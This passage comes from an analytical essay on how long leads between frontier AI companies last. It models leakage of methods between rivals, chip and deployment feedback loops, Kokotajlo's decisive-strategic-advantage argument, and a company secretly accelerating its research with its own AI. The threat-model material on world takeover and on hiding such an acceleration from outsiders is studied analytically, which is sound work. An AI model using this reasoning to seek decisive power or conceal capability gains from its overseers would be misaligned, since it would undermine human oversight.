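The individual intervals are less certain than the median. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after 12 weeks. If that counted as catching up, the longest lag after GPT-4's would fall from seven months to under three. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, well inside the margin of error. If that doesn't count as overtaking, OpenAI kept its first lead until Claude 3.5 Sonnet arrived, and GPT-4's lead lasted 15 months instead of a year. The most recent change of leader is just as close. Fable 5 was 0.3 points below GPT-5.5 Pro in the scores Epoch used for its July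 finding, but 0.8 above it in the September scores.

### Models nobody outside could use

All these measurements start when a model is released, which may be long after its developer first had it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, more than three months before Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead, and released it 16 days after Gemini. Google had the best released model for those 16 days, but OpenAI may have had an unreleased model that was at least as good.

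Delays before release don't distort the measured lag if every company waits equally long, but they do if the leader holds its best model back. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that selected partners were using it to find software flaws before any public release. Mythos Preview isn't among the record-holders on Epoch's index. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results from at least four tests, and a company that keeps a model private may not let anyone run them. A leader protecting a large lead would be especially likely to do this, so the index could miss the leads that matter most to the forecasts.

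A lag can be measured in full only once it has ended. Until a competitor matches Fable 5, the time since its release is a minimum for that lag. So if one company had pulled decisively ahead last month, a table of completed lags would not include that lead.

### Chips, methods and causes

A company's scores may also lag because it lacks chips rather than knowledge. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's V4-Pro came out eight and a half months after OpenAI's GPT-5 and has almost the same score. But Epoch estimates that V4-Pro took only about a seventh as much compute to train as GPT-5. At the rate of algorithmic progress that RAND cites, eight and a half months would cut the compute needed for the same score by only about half.

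On those figures, DeepSeek got more than three times as much out of its compute as ordinary progress would explain. It may have had better methods than OpenAI had used for GPT-5, or it may have gained from training on other companies' outputs. The figures may also be wrong, since Epoch calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative. If they are roughly right, DeepSeek could have been eight and a half months behind in scores without being behind in methods, and a company with its methods and OpenAI's chips would have caught up sooner.

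It is also impossible to tell from the length of a lag how the follower caught up. For example, R1 came four months after o1-preview, but that doesn't establish how much DeepSeek relied on distillation. AISI's hacking lag fell between 2025 and 2026, when Chinese developers were making heavy use of American models but were also gaining experience and publishing methods that the others could use.

Comparing the lag on individual skills might separate these causes better than the average lag does. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at the hardest hacking tasks. A model trained mainly on a closed model's answers should do worst where the closed model refuses to answer, and closed developers block many requests for working attacks. But the hardest tasks may just need more compute or more specialised training, so Kimi K3 could have had the same weakness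 even if Moonshot had copied nothing.

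## When leakage closes a gap and when the gap grows anyway

Rivals can get a method through departing staff, products or rediscovery. If these routes are independent and each operates at a steady rate, the rates add. Suppose five people know a method and five rivals are looking for it. At the rates used earlier, staff take it to a rival 0.375 times a year on average, and the rivals together rediscover it 1.5 times a year. The total is 1.875 times a year, so the first rival gets the method after 6.4 months on average.

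If no employee ever leaked the method, a rival would still have it after only 8 months on average. In four cases out of five, a rival finds the method independently before an employee leaks it, so the company gains little by stopping leaks. Stopping them helps much more when many people know the secret or few rivals are looking for it. The table shows this for rediscovery rates of 1.5 a year, as in the example, and 0.06 a year, which is implied by the roughly 16 years that differential cryptanalysis stayed secret.

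| People who know | Rediscoveries a year | Mean wait | Mean wait with no staff leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 6.4 months | 8 months |
| 50 | 1.5 | 2.3 months | 8 months |
| 5 | 0.06 | 28 months | Almost 17 years |
| 50 | 0.06 | 3.1 months | Almost 17 years |

Selling a product makes staff leaks matter less. If a launch triples the rate of rediscovery, the mean wait in the first row falls to 2.5 months, and stopping every staff leak would lengthen it by only about six days.

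Staff turnover can speed up rediscovery even when the method itself doesn't leak. A recruit who mentions only that her old employer solved a problem may prompt her new colleagues to work on it.

A rival that has the idea still needs time to use it. If this takes four months, the lead in the first row lasts 10.4 months on average instead of 6.4. A close competitor with idle chips and suitable data might need only a few weeks, while one that has to order chips might need a year. A recruit's tacit skill can shorten that delay, so the transfer rate understates what departing staff are worth to a rival.

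Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a follower would need to catch a leader that had stopped improving. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. As it catches up, it has less left to learn, so it slows down. Let *u* be the follower's speed from learning divided by its speed from its own research when the leader stops. If both companies had been moving at the same speed until then, and the follower's own research continues at a constant pace, the catch-up time is

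(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

times the original lag. A follower that gets 80% of its progress from the leader has *u* = 4, so it takes about twice as long to catch up as its lag suggests.

In Gan's main example, which also lets research speed up, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up, or 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows how much a shortage of chips can prolong a lead even when the leader's secrets are already leaking.

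### A steady stream of secrets

A leading company makes new advances while its old ones leak, so the gap depends on which happens faster. Let *x* be the natural logarithm of the leader's capability divided by the follower's. It is zero when they are level and about 0.69 when the leader is twice as capable. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models competition between two economic blocs. Without a term for how widely each bloc uses AI, his equation for the technology gap is

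d*x*/d*t* = *φ* + *λx*.

Here *φ* is the leader's advantage in producing new technology, in log units a year, and *λ* is the proportional rate at which the existing gap grows or shrinks. If followers learn what the leader knows, *λ* is negative, and |*λ*| is the closing rate. The gap *x* then settles at *φ*/|*λ*|, where new advances replace the advantage lost to leakage. If the leader stopped making new advances, the gap would halve every ln 2/|*λ*| years.

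Sytsma assumes the leader has this advantage for 3 to 24 months before it fades. A company with better researchers or more chips could keep it longer, so the table holds *φ* constant at 0.5 a year and starts the two sides level.

| *λ* | Half-life of the gap | Ratio after 3 months | Ratio after a year | Ratio in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 2.3 years | 1.13 | 1.54 | 5.3 |
| −2 | 4.2 months | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.3 |

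The closing rate makes an enormous difference in the long run but hardly any in the first three months, because there is little to leak while the gap is small and new.

The closing rate depends on the transfer rates above. If each secret reaches the follower 1.875 times a year on average, and the follower can use it at once, the closing rate is 1.875 and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's settles at about 1.3. But 1.875 was the rate at which a secret reached the first of five rivals. If the rivals are equally likely to get it and never learn from one another, each one's closing rate is only 0.375, and the leader ends up 3.8 times as capable as each of them. A leader therefore benefits when its rivals keep secrets from each other.

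If the follower gets each secret after 6.4 months on average and needs four more months to use it, the effective closing rate is about 1.2 a year. In Gan's example, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month by learning from the leader, which is a similar rate of about 1.3 a year. This similarity is weak evidence, because Gan chose the rate to match a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and measured capability on a different scale.

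We also can't infer the closing rate from the length of observed lags. The lag of about three months between leading AI companies corresponds to a ratio of 1.4 if capability doubles every six months. The equation gives that ratio both when *φ* is 0.5 and *λ* is −1.44 and when *φ* is 0.1 and *λ* is −0.29. So the companies may be close together because secrets leak quickly, or because none of them is much better than the others at making advances.

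A large, sudden advance would help distinguish between the two closing rates. Half of the gap it opened would disappear in about six months at the faster rate and in nearly two and a half years at the slower one. DeepSeek's quick response to o1-preview fits the faster rate better, but it is only one case.

Leakage can help a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it, because a follower that has caught up has nothing left to learn from the leader. Gan finds that a leader keeps its lead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. In the main example, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed when the two are equally capable, so the leader could slow down a lot before losing first place.

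### How a gap can grow while knowledge spreads

Sytsma's full equation has a third term:

d*x*/d*t* = *φ* + *λx* + *βz*.

The new quantity, *z*, is the gap in deployment, meaning how much more the leader's economy uses AI to do work. The coefficient *β* measures how much wider use improves the technology. Better technology also leads to wider use, so while chips are plentiful

d*z*/d*t* = *ξ* + *ρx* + *λ*₂*z*,

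where *ξ* is a temporary head start in deployment, *ρ* is the effect of better technology on use, and *λ*₂ is negative because the follower adopts AI too.

The gap can grow despite leakage if the leading company's experience with customers adds to its lead faster than leakage reduces it. For example, a company with a better coding assistant than its rivals might win more customers. Those customers' use of the assistant shows where it fails, and the company fixes those faults. Rivals may learn last year's methods in the meantime, but the company has gained another year of experience from its larger customer base.

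Once the initial advantages have faded and with *λ* still negative, the gap grows if

*βρ* > *λλ*₂.

With *λ* = −0.3 and *λ*₂ = −0.2, the right-hand side is 0.06. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09, so *x* grows, but only by about 5% a year. With *λ* = −2 and *λ*₂ unchanged, the right-hand side is 0.4, so *β* and *ρ*, if they are equal, would each have to exceed about 0.63 for *x* to grow.

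Chips can sustain a second loop. When a shortage of chips limits deployment, the leader can use its higher income to buy more of them. That lets it deploy more AI, learn more from its use and earn still more. The follower can't get chips through a leak. If *μ* is the effect of income on investment in chips and *λ*₃ is the rate at which the chip gap changes by itself, this loop can widen the gap when

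*βμ* > *λ*(*λ*₃ + *μ*).

With *μ* = 0.1 and *λ*₃ = −0.2, *β* must exceed 0.3 if *λ* is −0.3. If *λ* is −2, *β* must exceed 2, which is twice the highest value Sytsma considers. Faster leakage can therefore stop this loop even though it gives the follower no chips.

The gap can also grow because the leader's AI is better at AI research than the follower's. If this effect outweighs leakage, *λ* is positive, and the existing gap causes further growth. Sytsma treats a positive *λ* as the sign of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems make better AI systems at an increasing rate.

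### The simulations and their inputs

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with most of the coefficients drawn at random from wide ranges. In about half of them, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In 21% the gap tended to close. In the other 28% the gap grew more slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was only about 30% higher on average. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the initial advantage from three months to two years raised the share of hundredfold gaps from 46% to 62%, but barely changed the share in which the gap tended to close.

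Of the 2,024 simulations with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive *λ*. The chip loop accounted for 80 of the other 82 and the deployment loop for 2. But Sytsma drew *λ* evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, which makes it positive in 62.5% of draws, or about 2,500 runs. About 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative *λ*.

The figure of one half depends largely on the range Sytsma chose, and he doesn't offer it as a forecast. The 5% figure is more informative. Even at the slow rates of leakage he considered, a lead very rarely became overwhelming within 20 years unless AI progress sped up further AI progress.

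The most negative value of *λ*, −0.30, comes from studies of how quickly research and development loses value. The standard assumption is a loss of 15% a year, and Sytsma allowed for faster loss. But research can lose value because something better replaces it, even if no rival ever learns it, so these studies don't measure leakage between AI companies. A *λ* of −0.30 also implies a half-life of 2.3 years, which seems long for an industry in which staff change jobs freely and a rival matched o1 within months. Sytsma's equation covers the technology of whole economies, which probably spreads more slowly than a training method does between two companies in San Francisco.

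The value of *λ* also affects how often deployment can widen the gap. Sytsma draws *β* and *ρ* uniformly between 0 and 1. If *λ*₂ is −0.2 and chips are plentiful, 77% of draws satisfy the condition for a growing gap when *λ* is −0.3, but only 23% do when *λ* is −2.

The upper value of *λ* rests on a longer chain of assumptions. Sytsma starts from estimates by Eth and Davidson that AI software now improves by about 1.4 log units a year, which is a doubling every six months, and that automating AI research could make this three to six times as fast. He then calculates

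*λ* = *θ* × *s* × (*m* − 1) × 1.4,

where *m* is the speed-up, *s* is the share of software progress that matters for the economy's technology, and *θ* is the share of the speed-up that stays with the leader after others have copied what they can. With *m* = 4, *s* = 0.5 and *θ* = 0.25, the result is about 0.53, which he rounds to 0.5.

The value of *θ* is a guess about leakage, so the calculation assumes part of its own answer. The calculation also gives a rate of growth, whereas *λ* multiplies the existing gap. A *λ* of 0.5 adds 0.5 a year to the gap only when *x* is 1, which means the leader is already 2.7 times as capable as the follower.

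It seems more natural to count the speed-up as part of *φ* and to treat leakage separately. With the same *m* and *s*, the leader gains 2.1 log units a year before any leakage. It ends up about 2.9 times as capable as the follower if the closing rate is 2, and about 1,100 times as capable if the rate is 0.3.

That calculation leaves out the possibility that a bigger gap speeds up the leader's research. Suppose each unit of *x* adds *r* a year to the leader's advantage, and leakage closes the gap at rate *k*. Then *λ* = *r* − *k*, and the gap compounds only if *r* is larger than *k*. Nobody has measured *r*, but if it were 1, the gap would compound if *k* were 0.3 but not if *k* were 2.

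Sytsma also simulated what a follower could do after the leader's income had reached five times its own. The strongest policy restricted the leader's chips and slowed its research. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, it prevented that gap in about 12% of those with a positive *λ* and 93% of those with a negative *λ*. The policy lowered *λ* by only 0.06, so it couldn't stop the feedback when *λ* was 0.3. A steady leak of the leader's methods could lower *λ* by much more.

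### Kokotajlo's argument from speed

In his 2019 post for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo argued that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress were gradual and spread over many projects. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's description of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that one project could take over the world at 30% or more.

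Kokotajlo began with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships did the same to them. He thought that at several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be enough.

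Kokotajlo argued that a leading project can widen its lead without innovating faster than everyone else combined, because it can use other people's published advances while keeping its own secret. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 90 advances a year, while the leader finds 10 and the second project finds 8, and both keep theirs secret. The leader can use 100 new advances a year and the second project 98, so the leader's advantage grows by two advances a year even though it makes fewer than a tenth of the world's total.

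He didn't expect leaks to speed up in step with progress, because people would still work in ordinary companies and governments. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the designs out. He argued that a whole economy is much harder to seal than one AI project, and that England would have had to keep its secrets for decades. He also thought investors, a parent company or a government could support a project for about five years while it sold little.

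If a lag stays the same while progress speeds up, the capability gap grows. A company with a four-month lead is 1.6 times as capable as its rival when capability doubles every six months, and 16 times as capable when it doubles every month.

Kokotajlo's scenario is less favourable to his conclusion than he suggested. In it, leaks and sales cut the leader's one-year lead to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. But six months at 10 to 100 times that era's pace equals 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below the 30 years he thought sufficient.

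In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he found a more serious problem and concluded, "My original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A lead of 100 ideas amounts to one year if the follower gains 100 ideas a year, but only about five weeks if the follower gains 1,000.

He compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. This happens if each project relies entirely on its own ideas. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a lot.

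The leakage equation shows what would have to be true for the original argument to work. If the leader's capability grows by *g* log units a year, its long-run lead in years is

*φ* / (*g* × |*λ*|).

When progress speeds up, the lead stays the same only if *φ* rises as fast as *g* and the closing rate doesn't change. The table starts with a four-month lead and a capability that doubles every six months, and the doubling time then falls to one month.

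| The leader's own advantage, *φ* | Closing rate | Long-run ratio | Long-run lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises sixfold | Stays the same | 16 | 4 months |
| Rises sixfold | Doubles | 4 | 2 months |
| Rises sixfold | Rises sixfold | 1.6 | 20 days |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | 1.6 | 20 days |

Kokotajlo's first argument corresponds to the top row. His correction is that *φ* may rise more slowly than overall progress, which in the extreme case gives the bottom row.

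The closing rate would probably rise as well. Kokotajlo may be right that people won't change jobs or pass on secrets ten times as often, but rivals that also use AI to do research would rediscover methods sooner. In the example with five people who know the secret, if AI makes rediscovery six times as fast and leaves staff leaks unchanged, the total transfer rate rises fivefold, from 1.875 to 9.375 a year. AI could also help rivals understand leaked code and fit it into their own systems. So the top row seems unlikely if the leader's rivals have similar AI systems.

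It is also harder to keep selling nothing if AI is making the economy grow very fast, because investors who could fund the largest project one year may be unable to afford it two or three years later. A government could avoid this problem by taxing the growing economy. Christiano, whom Kokotajlo quotes in the review, agreed that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

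Kokotajlo still thinks a short lead could be decisive when progress is fast. He suggests that doing 30% of the important research at the start of several years of rapid progress would probably be enough for a single company. Such a company would have a larger *φ* in the equation, because more of the acceleration would come from its own work.

### A secret acceleration inside one company

A company could widen its lead by keeping a powerful AI system for its own research. Its rivals would then continue at the old pace, with no product to study and no similar AI to speed up rediscovery.

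Suppose two companies start level, and capability normally doubles every six months. One of them secretly progresses four times as fast, the speed-up Sytsma uses. The table shows the ratio of its capability to its rival's.

| Time since the start | No leakage | Closing rate 0.3 | Closing rate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 8 | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| 1 year | 64 | 36 | 6 |
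| 2 years | 4,096 | 520 | 7.7 |

At a closing rate of 2, the capability ratio never exceeds 8, however long the acceleration lasts. But leakage has little effect in the first three months, so a company that could do something decisive with a ratio of 2 or 3 might succeed even if its secrets leak. A company that needed a ratio of 50 would have to keep its methods very secure for more than a year.

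The table assumes a constant speed-up. Gan's scenario, in which AI research gets faster as the AI improves, is worse for the follower. The leader takes 18 months to go from automating the engineering work of AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. On Gan's scale, it covers the second half of that distance in the last three months. A follower that closes 10.6% of the gap each month by learning from the leader could close only about 27% of it in those three months, even if the leader stood still.

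Keeping such an acceleration secret would be difficult but perhaps not impossible. Outsiders can see data centres being built, but they can't easily tell whether the chips inside are being used to serve customers or for research. The company could sell older models to pay its bills. Employees might speak out, but people have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI that they might not believe the employees without documents. Investors would be harder to satisfy because they usually want to see user growth. A government that knew about the project might also want to control it.

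The evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes mainly from companies' reports about their own internal use of AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes these reports, but also that there is no agreed way to measure how much of the research AI has automated. A large gain on one task can mean a small gain overall. If researchers spend 30% of their time writing code and AI makes that three times as fast, they work only 1.25 times as fast overall.

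Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether AI could keep improving itself and how soon. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues from preliminary evidence that better software alone could compress years of advances into months or less, and calls for governments to prepare.

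Whether a company could achieve this in secret depends partly on whether it needs more chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether AI researchers could make up for a shortage of compute. Sceptics say they couldn't, because they would still have to test ideas in large experiments. If experiments take up a quarter of research time and can't go any faster, research can become at most four times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. The company would then need more chips to go faster, and rivals could see it buying them.

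A follower with many chips and a weaker model might also try to keep up by running more copies of that model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the simple theoretical models in which this always works imply, awkwardly, that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's early work on GPT. If that is wrong, rivals can't match a company with a much better private model by buying chips, and would have to obtain or discover its methods.
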